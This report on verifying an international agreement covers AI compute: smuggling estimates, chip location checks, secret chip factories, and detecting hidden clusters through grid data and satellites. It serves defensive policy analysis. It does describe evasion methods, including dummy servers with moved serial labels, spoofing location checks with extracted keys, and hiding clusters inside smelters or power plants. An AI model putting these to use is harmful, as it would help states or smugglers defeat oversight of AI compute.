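| Chips leaving legal channels | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Sales inside China | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The combined figure runs through the end of 2025 and would be about a third of China's AI compute. The two methods roughly agree, which is reassuring, though they share some cases. The combined range is narrower partly because the researchers averaged random draws from the two estimates, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat wider. An earlier estimate by an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk was lower, at 452,000, but its range of 194,000 to 1.3 million overlaps most of Epoch AI's.

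The low end of Epoch AI's range would fill ten clusters of 29,000 H100e, the middle value 23, and the high end 55. The low and high ends differ by 45 clusters, so an outsider who relied on these figures could not tell whether there was one cluster more or fewer.

Outsiders put these estimates together from court papers and newspaper reports. A treaty that opened the companies' own records could let a verifier count the chips produced instead of estimating. Nvidia knows how many chips it sold and to whom, and server makers have serial numbers, repair claims and shipping papers. These records would be less useful for locating chips, because they usually stop at the first buyer, and smugglers choose a first buyer that looks respectable.

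China could fill much of this gap if it wanted to. Epoch AI notes that selling the banned chips is legal inside China, so Chinese dealers have little reason to hide their accounts from their own government. An agreement could promise not to punish anyone for smuggled chips declared by a certain date. The verifier could then check China's declaration against the outsiders' range. If China declared only 100,000 smuggled H100e, well below the low end, the verifier would have good reason to ask about the rest.

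### What the smuggling cases show

Two cases account for almost nine-tenths of the H100e on Epoch AI's list, and neither had been proved in court when the list came out. The larger case involves servers from the American company Supermicro. In March 2026 prosecutors charged one of its co-founders and two other men with conspiring to send servers to China. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use, and that servers worth at least $510 million went to China in a few weeks of spring 2025. Supermicro is not a defendant, as its *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) points out.

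The men allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of non-working dummy servers to satisfy the manufacturer's auditors and, later, inspectors from the Commerce Department. They are said to have used a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto the dummies. Verifiers therefore cannot rely on counting boxes and reading labels. They would need to pick some machines at random, switch them on and test them.

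Comparing the order with the buyer's electricity supply would have raised questions sooner. Grunewald writes that the buyer, reportedly a firm in Bangkok, would have needed more than 100 megawatts to run the servers. All the data centers in Thailand together have a few hundred megawatts.

The evidence on Megaspeed is weaker. Two of the eight data center operators that Nvidia told officials it had visited said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling. The Department of Justice (2026), in a joint statement with the Commerce Department, confirmed in November that it was leading a criminal investigation but announced no charges against the company. If Nvidia is right that it later found nearly all the chips, Epoch AI's list shrinks by about 40 percent. The model allows for the possibility that none of the missing Megaspeed chips went to China.

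According to Grunewald, two people told The Information that a Megaspeed executive had helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China. If they are right, and if most of those shipments are not already on Epoch AI's list, smuggling was larger than the known cases suggested. Cases with firmer proof are far smaller. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* describes guilty pleas by a Houston company, Hao Global, and its owner. Epoch AI attributes 1,776 H100e of smuggled chips to the company.

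Public records reveal even less. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a study for the research group C4ADS, used Chinese procurement records, trade data and company registers to trace three routes. Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips in about six months, often inside larger contracts. Fifty shipments worth $13.4 million passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia on their way to Hong Kong and mainland China. The third route runs through companies such as Megaspeed whose real owners are hard to identify. Kondi says the figures almost certainly understate the trade. The Supermicro allegation supports this, since the shipments and university purchases together come to less than 1 percent of the amount alleged. A verifier could use such records to learn the routes, but they would be almost useless for estimating how many chips had taken them.

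These cases mostly involve companies trying to make money. A state would have more resources, and one may already be involved. In November the New York Times reported that a working group in China's Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian intelligence agency, had helped Chinese companies buy and smuggle advanced chips. The Hitavada's *China’s spy agency made advanced AI chips priority* (2026) summarizes the report, which cites current and former security officials in Asia, Europe and the United States. China has rejected related allegations of espionage as "pure fabrication".

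If the report is accurate, the intelligence agency that organized the smuggling could also hide chips from inspectors far better than a broker could. But the agency would presumably know where many of the chips are, so China could make a fairly complete declaration under a treaty if its leaders decided to.

Some chips are hard to account for even though nobody has hidden them. In *Where Are the Chips Now?*, the political commentator Crawford (2026) cites a Reuters report of about 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong warehouses, waiting for Beijing to allow them into the mainland. That is almost as many as Epoch AI's middle estimate for all smuggling. A treaty negotiator would want these chips counted before they leave the warehouses.

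### Can a chip prove where it is?

Engineers have proposed locating chips by timing a signal's trip to them and back. A trusted server, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back. The signature shows which chip replied, and the delay sets a maximum distance, because no signal travels faster than light, about 300 kilometers per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 5 milliseconds, the signal traveled at most 1,500 kilometers there and back, so the chip is within 750 kilometers of the landmark.

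Suppose a chip is supposed to be in Singapore. The nearest part of mainland China is nearly 2,000 kilometers away, so a signal from a server in Singapore would take at least 13 milliseconds to get there and back. If the chip replies in 5 milliseconds, it cannot be in mainland China. A reply in 40 milliseconds proves very little, since the chip could be in China or on a slow connection in Singapore. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* explains that this method is harder to fool than satellite positioning, though less precise, because someone can add delay but cannot remove it.

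The best recent assessment comes from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviewed Jacob Feldgoise, who co-wrote the assessment. The CSET team compared physical inspections, inspections by mail and by video, inventory software and several kinds of geolocation, including signal delay. The team judged only physical inspections and signal delay to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. In simulations of more than 10 million combinations of costs and smuggling, inspections never found more smuggled chips per dollar than signal delay did. Feldgoise still describes the limitations of signal delay as serious and recommends inspections as a supplement. He expects signal delay to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but not to stop it.

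CSET studied smugglers, and the result may not apply to a government that hides chips on its own territory. Such a government would have the time and laboratories to extract a chip's secret key. A small device in Singapore could then use the key to respond to location checks in place of a chip that was somewhere else. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, by Tee and Happel, proposes identifying a chip instead by tiny differences in its hardware, which would be harder to copy than a key. The method identified up to 100 percent of chips correctly, but only in small tests.

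Enforcing export controls requires knowing which country a chip is in, but a treaty verifier would often need to know whether a chip in Guizhou is in the declared data center or in a warehouse an hour's drive away. Each millisecond of uncertainty in the reply time adds as much as 150 kilometers of uncertainty about the chip's location, so a landmark in another city couldn't distinguish between the two sites. A landmark inside the declared data center could, because a reply within 20 microseconds would put the chip within 3 kilometers. The verifier would have to protect that landmark, which would require access to the building.

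A chip with no network connection cannot reply to a location check. For offline data centers, the CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for an American law on chip security, suggests regular on-site audits. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* says that a firmware update would be enough to add location verification to existing chips, but the owner of a hidden chip would be unlikely to install it. If a chip's serial number is in the ledger and the chip stops replying, the verifier can list it as missing within days, while with an annual audit that might take a year.

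China has already objected to location tracking in AI chips. In 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over what it called "serious security issues", including alleged tracking in the H20 chip (Schneier, 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). China might accept tracking that it helped design and that also covered American chips. Huawei's chips would need the same feature, and the United States would have to decide whether to trust it.

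### Secret chip factories

A ledger is wrong from the start if a state makes chips in an undeclared factory. Such a factory would not need a large output. If its chips were half as fast as an H100, it would need 58,000 of them to match 29,000 H100s. Even if only 30 percent of its dies worked, it could make that many from about 3,100 wafers of the same size. Over a year that is about 260 wafers a month, whereas a large commercial factory processes tens of thousands a month.

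But a small factory needs nearly the same variety of equipment as a large one. A modern chip goes through hundreds of steps on dozens of kinds of machine, and the factory needs at least one of each. It also needs very clean air, special gases, engineers who have done the work before, and a supply of fast memory. Dispersing the steps among several sites would be especially awkward, since a wafer goes back to some machines many times.

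The hardest machine to get is the one that prints the circuit pattern. ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines weigh about 180 tonnes, and the company has never delivered one to China. China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, instead uses older machines that print a fine pattern in several passes, which takes longer and produces more faulty dies. A state that wanted a secret factory would probably do the same, as Iraq did with its magnets.

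Outsiders have only rough estimates of China's open production of AI chips. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who runs American export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. The research firm SemiAnalysis expected several times as many, largely because Huawei still had a stock of dies from TSMC. In September Bloomberg reported plans to make about 600,000 of Huawei's leading chip in 2026. Estimates of declared output differ so much that the output of an undeclared line could easily go unnoticed.

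China is also trying to build its own extreme-ultraviolet machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team including former ASML engineers had completed a prototype in a secure laboratory in Shenzhen early that year. It filled most of a factory floor and could produce extreme-ultraviolet light, but had not yet made working chips. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. The prototype apparently existed for most of a year before the public heard of it. That is a discouraging delay for such a large machine, although intelligence agencies may have known earlier.

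Purchases are the most promising evidence of a secret factory. A handful of companies in the Netherlands, Japan and the United States make most of the advanced chipmaking equipment, and their engineers often visit to keep it running. The light-sensitive chemicals used to print circuit patterns spoil within months, so a factory has to keep buying them. In 2023, according to Bloomberg, the American chip industry's trade association warned its members that Huawei was secretly building up a network of factories under other companies' names. The buildings were in plain view, but Huawei allegedly hid that it owned them. Equipment makers would have had a direct interest in knowing who the owner was, because they were legally barred from selling many products to Huawei.

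A secret chip line would be harder to detect from equipment purchases in a country that buys as much as China does. China spent about $50 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, so a secret line costing $1 billion would have been 2 percent of that year's spending. A verifier would also need a ledger of the machines and their locations. China is replacing foreign equipment with its own as fast as it can, so foreign sales records will cover less of its equipment each year. Scher and Thiergart add a more speculative worry, that very capable AI systems might find ways to make advanced chips without the usual supply chain.

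Verifiers have more time to find a secret chip factory than a secret data center. A new chip factory usually takes two years or more to build and many more months to produce good chips, and each wafer then takes about three months to process. If outsiders found secret chip factories and data centers at the rate they found secret nuclear plants, they would have a 37 percent chance of finding a factory within three years, compared with 9 percent for a data center that needs only seven months.

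## Looking for hidden sites through electricity use

A chip ledger can show that thousands of chips are missing but not where they went. To run, those chips need a steady supply of electricity, which somebody has to generate and deliver. During the Cold War, intelligence analysts had some success using electricity to measure secret nuclear plants.

### Reading the Urals power grid

In the late 1950s the CIA wanted to know how much bomb material the Soviet Union was making in the closed cities of the Ural Mountains. A plant at Verkh-Neyvinsk enriched uranium by gaseous diffusion, pumping uranium gas through a long series of porous barriers. The pumps used so much electricity that analysts could estimate the plant's output from its power supply.

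*The Decryption of a Picture* (Lowenhaupt, 1967) describes how the CIA got such an estimate. In August 1958 Charles Reeves, a CIA analyst who had once controlled the flow of power around Boston, noticed a photograph in the Soviet magazine *Ogonyok*. It showed the control room for the Urals grid, with a wall-sized diagram of power plants, lines and substations. The censor had taped over the names and meters and cropped the edges.

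Reeves began with an unusually long panel in one corner. The Kama hydroelectric station had 24 small generators and would need a long panel. A diagram of its line connections in a Soviet trade journal also matched. From Kama he could follow known lines to neighboring stations. British visitors had counted five turbines at one power plant and eight at another, which helped him identify the dots on the board that stood for turbines. By his own estimate he used 103 Soviet articles, reports from 4 delegations and 11 returned prisoners of war, and about 25 local photographs. One Soviet book mentioned a new 102-mile line running "to Sverdlovsk" from a power plant in the north. Reeves measured 102 miles along the railroad and reached Verkh-Neyvinsk.

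In April 1959 he estimated the plant's supply at 1,000 megawatts, plus or minus 15 percent. Photographs taken by a U-2 spy plane that July showed that his estimate was only about 10 percent too high. The plant was a very large load even for the Urals, where the CIA's *Electric Power in the Ural Region, USSR* estimated a total capacity of about 6,500 megawatts.

However, Reeves was estimating the power supplied to plants whose locations the CIA already knew or suspected. He also couldn't always tell from the power supply what a site was for. He calculated that up to 100 megawatts went to an unidentified complex near Nizhnyaya Tura, but it took U-2 photographs to show that the Soviets built and stored nuclear weapons there.

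### How centrifuges removed the signal

Producing enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb from natural uranium takes roughly 5,000 separative work units, the unit engineers use to measure enrichment. Italy's energy research agency, ENEA (2007), gives 2,400 to 2,500 kilowatt-hours per unit for gaseous diffusion and 50 to 60 for centrifuges. La Radioactivité's *The first enrichment process, a large consumer of electricity* gives nearly the same figures and reports that France's diffusion plant, at full capacity, needed the electricity from three or four nuclear reactors.

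A diffusion plant that does 5,000 units of work a year therefore uses about 12 million kilowatt-hours, an average of 1.4 megawatts. Centrifuges can do the same work with 250,000 kilowatt-hours, or about 30 kilowatts. Even Verkh-Neyvinsk's whole output would have required only about 21 megawatts with modern centrifuges. This low power demand is why power supply contributed so little to the discovery of Natanz and Fordow.

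An AI cluster uses far more electricity. The table compares these loads with equipment on the American grid, using sizes from *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026).

| Load | Average power | Roughly equivalent to |
|---|---|---|
| Verkh-Neyvinsk, 1959 | 1,000 MW | Several high-voltage lines |
| 29,000 H100s | 38 MW | Six neighborhood feeder lines |
| One of seven sites with 5,000 H100s each | 6.5 MW | One whole feeder line |
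| Diffusion plant, one bomb a year | 1.4 MW | One large transformer outside a commercial building |
| Centrifuge plant, one bomb a year | 30 kW | One transformer on a pole outside some houses |
| 16 H100s | 26 kW | The same pole transformer |

A cluster of 29,000 H100s uses more than a thousand times as much power as the centrifuge plant. Electricity use can therefore help verifiers find hidden compute in a way that it largely no longer helps nuclear inspectors find enrichment plants, though the cluster would still be a small share of the load on a large grid.

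### Why national totals cannot reveal a cluster

A 38-megawatt cluster that ran all year would use about 0.33 terawatt-hours, or about 0.003 percent of the more than 10,000 terawatt-hours China uses annually. If China's consumption grows by 5 percent a year, it rises by the cluster's annual use about every six hours.

Wasil and colleagues mention researchers who compared China's national electricity consumption with its reported economic growth and suspected that the growth was exaggerated. But economic growth affects the whole total, while a hidden cluster uses much less power than the errors in that total. Power lines alone lose a few percent of the electricity they carry, and that share of China's supply would run about a thousand such clusters.

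The CIA faced a similar problem in the Urals. While Reeves traced power lines, the agency's economists tried to estimate how much electricity the atomic plants used by subtracting ordinary consumption from the region's total generation. That was conceivable when one plant took around a seventh of the region's capacity. To find 38 megawatts in China this way, a verifier would have to know all other electricity use in the country to within a few thousandths of a percent.

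### What local grid data can show

The cluster is much easier to detect near its grid connection. Substations lower the voltage of power from high-voltage lines and send it to most customers over feeder lines. A typical American feeder carries about 6 megawatts, so a 38-megawatt site would need its own connection to a substation or a high-voltage line. It would also need large transformers, which manufacturers usually build to order and deliver on special trucks. Baker and colleagues suggest that records from suppliers of data center equipment could expose hidden sites. Transformer orders could do the same, but China makes more transformers than any other country, so many of these purchases would be domestic and a verifier would need the manufacturers' own records.

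Dispersing compute across smaller sites weakens this evidence. A 6.5-megawatt site could run on three transformers of the kind utilities buy in quantity for shopping centers and factories, so the order would not stand out.

The hourly pattern of use is harder to disguise. Most businesses use much more power by day than by night, so their load factor, the ratio of average load to peak load, is about one half. A training run draws power around the clock, so its load factor is close to 1. Parshall, of the Canary Institute, looked for commercial buildings that average at least 50 kilowatts and have a load factor above 0.9. There were 6 in a sample of 796 measured buildings, and about 8 in 492,000 in a computer model of American buildings.

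Those two results differ by a factor of about 500. If the measured sample were representative, the United States would have some 3,700 such buildings instead of 8. The sample was not chosen to represent the country, so the real number may be lower, but even 3,700 would be few enough to visit. An owner could avoid suspicion by training only at night, but would then need twice as many chips.

Parshall also shows how a utility can find a load without looking at the customer's meter. The power entering a stretch of grid must equal the power leaving it, apart from losses. If a substation sends out 6 megawatts and the meters beyond it add up to 5.5, half a megawatt is going unrecorded. In data from the Caltech campus, this comparison reduced the background noise to about 4 or 5 kilowatts, low enough that switching on 16 H100s would stand out clearly. The method may perform worse on an ordinary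 grid, because the campus has accurate billing meters while utilities use cruder instruments on feeders, for which Parshall had no comparable data.

Canada has tried something similar on a large scale. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year, an average of 97 megawatts. Parshall estimates that the theft was spread over about 4,000 sites, each drawing 20 to 40 kilowatts. The utility, BC Hydro, compared readings from about 9,000 devices and cut the theft by more than 80 percent.

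That is encouraging, because the stolen power would have run two or three clusters of 29,000 H100s, and it was far more dispersed than a state would probably want its chips to be. But BC Hydro had a strong reason to look because it was the victim, and it was looking for theft. A hidden data center that pays its bills has a meter like any other customer, and the power supplied matches the power billed, so only the size and shape of its load would look odd.

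Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, argue that as the compute needed for a violation falls, the search for hidden sites becomes unworkable before chip tracking or the monitoring of declared sites does. Small facilities look like ordinary buildings, so there are far more buildings to check. Parshall's findings suggest that with detailed grid data, the search would remain workable for smaller sites than one might expect. Without such data, Koopmanschap and Barten are probably right.

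### Electricity that never reaches the grid

Parshall excludes sites that generate their own power, a large omission when the violator is a state. Wasil and colleagues list putting a data center inside a power plant as an obvious way to evade energy monitoring.

Gas turbines are the quickest option. xAI ran its Memphis cluster partly on them while it waited for a bigger grid connection. A 38-megawatt site would burn about 240,000 cubic meters of gas a day, assuming the turbines turn 38 percent of the fuel's energy into electricity. Supplying that much gas would require a pipeline or around nine tanker trucks of liquefied gas a day. A pipeline operator's records would show a large new customer with no obvious product. If the site sat on a remote gas field, the gas might never pass through a meter, but the turbines would still need parts and regular servicing.

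Hydropower needs no fuel deliveries, and China has tens of thousands of small hydroelectric stations, many of them in the mountains of the southwest. Most are too small to power a hidden site. A station with a drop of 100 meters must pass about 43 cubic meters of water a second to generate 38 megawatts. If river gauges record that flow and the grid receives no power from the station, the electricity must be going somewhere else. Output also falls in the dry season, so the owner would have to shut down some chips for months or bring in power from the grid, which would create the record the owner was trying to avoid.

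A large coal plant would hide the load better. Such plants commonly use around 5 percent of their output to run their own pumps, fans and coal mills, or about 50 megawatts at a 1,000-megawatt plant. A cluster in the next building would raise the plant's apparent use of its own power to nearly 90 megawatts. A verifier who knew how much coal the plant burned could notice that it delivered too little electricity, but the missing share would be less than 4 percent, and the quality of coal varies by more than that. Meters on the generators would make the comparison much more reliable, because then the fuel would not matter.

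Small reactors leave the fewest routine traces. Scher and Thiergart point out that the US Navy has at least 100 reactors, each able to produce tens to low hundreds of megawatts of electricity. A naval reactor can run for years on one load of fuel and would already belong to an organization used to secrecy. They think a state could secretly assemble hundreds of megawatts in ways like this, though not easily. A new reactor would take years to build and would attract attention from people who watch for nuclear weapons programs. An existing reactor at a military base is a more realistic worry. A verifier could ask the state to account for each one, but navies would strongly resist that.

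All of these plants give off heat as well as electricity, and so do the chips, which matters for a search from above.

### A cluster inside a factory

A hidden cluster may not need a new power supply if it can use one that a steelworks or smelter already has. Parshall assumes that the cluster would stand out if it drew more than a fifth of its host's power, so the host must use at least five times as much power as the cluster.

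Parshall counts only about fifty industrial sites in the United States suitable for a cluster of 20,000 H100s, which draws about 32 megawatts. They are refineries, chemical complexes, steel mills, smelters and chip factories, all in heavily documented industries, and inspectors could visit every one. China makes more than half of the world's steel and aluminum, so it must have many more suitable sites.

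Aluminum smelters would be especially good places to hide a cluster. A smelter that makes 500,000 tonnes a year uses about 13.3 megawatt-hours per tonne, or roughly 760 megawatts on average, so a 38-megawatt cluster would add only 5 percent. The smelter also runs day and night, so its load is already as flat as a data center's. A verifier could compare the electricity used with the metal produced, because the cluster would raise apparent consumption to about 14 megawatt-hours per tonne. But some smelters without a hidden cluster also use that much, so the comparison would only flag places to inspect, and an owner could keep a smelter from being flagged by overstating how much metal it made.

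Splitting the cluster opens up more hosts, since a 6.5-megawatt site needs one that uses only 33 megawatts. It also gives the verifier more chances. Suppose that a state hides its chips at *k* hosts, that inspectors choose hosts at random, and that they always find chips if chips are there. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one site, they must visit this share of all possible hosts:

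share = 1 − 0.05^(1/*k*)

The share of hosts that inspectors must visit is 95 percent for a single site, 35 percent for seven sites, and less than 0.2 percent for 1,800 sites of 16 chips each. Since there are more small hosts than large ones, the number of visits falls more slowly than the share. Parshall finds that in many scenarios the United States would need about as many inspections as its workplace safety agency already carries out, some 30,000 a year. A government could manage that many when checking its own companies, but it is far more than any major power has allowed another's inspectors to carry out.

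### Bitcoin miners after China's 2021 ban

China has already searched its grid for one kind of hidden computing, bitcoin mining. Miners run specialized computers around the clock to make enormous numbers of guesses at a mathematical puzzle, and a correct guess earns new bitcoins. This uses a great deal of electricity. China was one of the world's main centers for mining when it banned the practice in mid-2021.

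CoinDesk's *China Can't Seem to Stop Bitcoin Mining* (2022) reports that Cambridge University's data, the usual measure of what happened next, put China's share of world mining at 34.3 percent in June 2021 and zero in July. Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) reports that the share was still zero in August, then 22.3 percent in September and 21.1 percent the following January, second only to the United States.

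The Cambridge researchers point out that nobody could build that much hidden mining in a month. They infer locations from the internet addresses of miners who connect to a few mining pools, which are groups that combine their guesses and share the winnings. Miners can disguise their addresses, and the researchers think that many in China kept mining through the summer while appearing to be abroad, then stopped hiding their location. The same data show noticeable mining in Germany and Ireland, where the researchers know of no significant activity. The sample is also limited. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, its participating pools represented 32 to 38 percent of world mining, and most of them once had headquarters in China.

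The ban did reduce mining at first. Worldwide mining power, which can be estimated without knowing where miners are, fell to about 57 exahashes (billion billion guesses) a second in late June, well under half its level that January. Many Chinese miners had therefore shut down or moved, though a large but unknown number stayed.

Later estimates also indicate that Bitcoin mining continued in China after the 2021 ban. In November 2025, Reuters' *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban* cited one estimate that China had 14 percent of the world's mining and another of 15 to 20 percent. Miners told Reuters that they were using cheap power in Xinjiang that the grid could not carry elsewhere, and a source at an equipment maker pointed to surplus data center capacity. Sales figures support the trend, with Canaan, a maker of mining machines, earning 2.8 percent of its revenue in China in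 2022 and 30.3 percent in 2024. The latest figure, in Philpot's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2026), is 12.2 percent, or about 115 exahashes a second. That is 8 percent less than a year earlier, which Philpot attributes to enforcement in Xinjiang.

The 14 and 12.2 percent figures both come from Hashrate Index, a data service owned by Luxor, a mining services company. Its *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026) says that the estimates blend pool data with machine sales and software use, so they depend less on internet addresses than Cambridge's did. They are still rough, but if 115 exahashes per second is about right, and the machines use around 20 joules per trillion guesses, banned mining in China draws some 2.3 gigawatts. That would power sixty clusters of 29,000 H100s.

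### How officials found the miners

CoinDesk (2021) reported that State Grid, the company that runs most of China's electricity network, told its provincial branches to "clean up and crack down" on cryptocurrency mines. The Block reported that officials and state companies searched for abnormal power consumption and traced internet addresses to find them.

Internet traffic produced the best-documented results. Jiangsu province identified 4,502 addresses that were exchanging data with mining pools, and Forkast reports that they consumed a combined 260,000 kilowatt-hours a day. That averages about 11 megawatts in total and 2.4 kilowatts per address, which is less than many single mining machines use. About a fifth of the addresses belonged to public institutions, according to Bloomberg (2021). Neighboring Zhejiang screened 4,699 addresses and linked 184 of them to 77 public bodies. Inspectors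 then visited 20 of those bodies, according to another CoinDesk (2021) story.

An AI cluster would be harder to trace this way. Miners have to stay in contact with a pool whose servers are known, but a cluster in a single building could train a model with no outside connection, and one split among several sites could use private lines.

The mining ban suggests that a national order does not remove a large, profitable load when local officials want it to stay. Some local governments had more electricity and data center capacity than they could use, which gave them a reason to tolerate miners. It is unclear how hard local officials tried to find the miners, so the ban is weaker evidence that even a powerful government cannot find gigawatts of hidden computing on its own grid.

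The miners were also hiding from their own government, whereas a government that broke a treaty could have the grid operator's help. State Grid could connect the site, keep it out of the published figures, and explain away a flat load that it would have reported for a bitcoin miner. A foreign verifier would have none of the meter readings that Chinese officials could demand in 2021. Wasil and colleagues suggest that states might obtain grid data by spying. Spying might confirm a suspicion about one site, but it is unlikely to provide years of readings from every substation in a province.

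### The grid data an agreement would need

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a draft treaty under which inspectors would visit any facility with anomalously high power use. It argues that electricity data are easier to share than most intelligence because they are less sensitive. However, the Soviet Union classified the Urals grid because power figures revealed its nuclear program. An enemy could also use a detailed grid map to choose which substations to bomb. Sharing electricity data would therefore require both sides to give up information of military value.

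To find the smaller clusters that would matter under a complete halt, the verifier would need a list of all customers above about 1 megawatt, with their locations, declared business and transformer sizes. A country like China would have tens of thousands of such customers. The verifier would also need hourly readings for those customers and the substations that supply them, starting some time before the agreement, so that it could compare a new load with what was there earlier. Power plants, and factories that generate their own electricity, would have to report the output of each generator, not just what they sell to the grid.

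A dishonest operator could falsify these records, but doing so consistently would be hard. If it deleted a 38-megawatt customer, the same 38 megawatts would still appear at the substation, on the line that feeds it and at a power plant, so the operator would have to alter all of those readings too. A verifier could check for falsification by installing its own sealed meters at a few randomly chosen substations and moving them to others from time to time.

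Lying about what a customer does would be much simpler. The operator could report the load correctly but list the data center as a chemical plant, and the electricity totals would still balance. Meters can't detect this, so grid data are of little use unless inspectors can visit customers of their choice at short notice, especially those with large, flat loads or too little output for the power they use.

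The operator could hand over each month's readings at the end of the month instead of live. The delay would make them less useful for planning an attack, and inspectors would still have about ten weeks to reach a new site before it finished a 100-day training run.

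## Searching with satellites, including for underground sites

A verifier can photograph a state's territory from orbit without the state's permission, which it would need to read the state's electricity meters. In the early 1960s only the United States and the Soviet Union could take such photographs. Today researchers with modest budgets buy satellite images to estimate how much computing power a data center holds. But these researchers usually already know roughly where the data center is, and a verifier looking for an undeclared site would not.

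### What the sensors measure

Optical satellites record reflected sunlight, so they cannot image the ground at night or through cloud. Thermal satellites record the infrared radiation that warm surfaces give off. Radar satellites send out microwave pulses and record the echoes, which works in darkness and through cloud. Radar would have helped American analysts study Jinkouhe, which lies in a cloudy gorge. Two radar images from the same orbit can also show that the ground has sunk by a centimeter or so, as it may above a new tunnel.

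| Satellite | What it records | Width of one pixel | Typical time between images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel-2 (free) | Sunlight | 10 meters | 5 days |
| Commercial optical | Sunlight | 30 to 50 centimeters | About a day, to order |
| Landsat 8 and 9 (free) | Heat | 100 meters | 8 days |
| HotSat-2 | Heat | 3.5 meters | To order |
| Commercial radar | Microwave echoes | 25 centimeters to a few meters | About a day, to order |

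A large cooling-tower fan is about 5.5 meters across. It spans 18 pixels in a 30-centimeter image but only half a pixel in a free Sentinel-2 image, so Sentinel-2 can show a newly cleared field but not the equipment later installed there. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* gives image prices from roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. At the lowest price, imaging all of China once would cost about $144 million, which a large state could easily afford. But someone would then have to search some 38 trillion pixels if the images were taken at 50-centimeter resolution.

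### How analysts recognize a data center

The best time to spot a data center is during construction. According to the Federation of American Scientists, an analyst can follow the clearing of the land, the foundations, the steel frame, the roof, the outer walls, and the cooling and electrical equipment. Before the roof goes on, the foundations may show where the rows of racks will stand. The finished hall is a large, pale building that looks like a warehouse but lacks the trucks and loading areas along a warehouse's edges.

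Epoch AI's *Methodology* identifies data centers by three outdoor features that seldom occur together elsewhere: cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and a substation. None of these is a sure sign. Chinese substations are often enclosed in their own buildings, and a substation next to a data hall may serve a neighboring factory. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious fans outside, though a single one can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch AI expects that design to become less practical as chips draw more power in less space.

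Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) applies these methods to a site in Inner Mongolia. Builders began clearing the land in October 2023, and the first building was running by June 2025. The second date comes from colored smears on the cooling-tower fans. Many satellites record each color at a slightly different moment, so only a turning fan leaves a smear. In March 2026 water vapor hung over the first building's towers. Another building had cooling towers but no vapor, and a crane still stood over it, so Epoch AI judged that it was not yet fully running. Analysts in the 1970s misjudged Jinkouhe's start-up date by years. At Horinger, outsiders could date the start of each building to within a few months, though the owner was not trying to hide anything.

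### From fans to megawatts

The number and size of the cooling units give an estimate of IT power, the electricity that goes to the computing equipment itself:

IT power = heat removed per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead, a number slightly above 1, allows for heat from lights and power supplies. Epoch AI used the specifications of hundreds of products to model how much heat each unit removes, based on features such as the number and width of its fans. At a Google building in Omaha, it counted seven cooling towers with two fans each, and the model gave a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the building implies nearly the same figure.

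Most estimates are less exact. In theory, the true figure could be twice or half the estimate. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, its estimates fell between 77 and 118 percent of that figure, and it believes 80 percent of estimates are within a factor of 1.4. The 77 to 118 percent range makes the estimates look somewhat more accurate than they are, because Epoch AI had adjusted its model using the same comparison figures. Misidentifying equipment causes larger errors. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

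An error of a factor of 1.4 is small enough for tracking an industry but large for a verifier. Epoch AI estimates that Horinger has 170 megawatts of IT power, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 120 to 240 megawatts. The upper end is nearly 70 megawatts above the estimate, and a cluster of 29,000 H100s needs only 38. A state could therefore hide a significant cluster inside a single declared site, and an outsider counting fans would not notice.

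Power is also an uncertain guide to computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that Horinger has 81,000 H100e. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* (2026) describes a site with almost the same IT power, 169 megawatts, but only 32,000 H100e. The estimate is lower because the site probably uses Nvidia's H20, a much slower chip. Satellite images don't show which chips are inside, so Epoch AI infers the chip type from company statements and sales data.

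### Checking a known site and finding an unknown one

Satellite images work very well for checking what an owner says about a known site. In April 2025 the developer of a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that its steel structures were complete. The Federation of American Scientists compared the announcement with an image from earlier that month that showed unfinished foundations. The steel still appeared incomplete in August. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported a similar mismatch in Tennessee, where images suggested the site had only 350 megawatts of cooling. The owner has since added much more, and Epoch AI now lists Colossus 2 as the largest AI data center in the world, at 1,246 megawatts.

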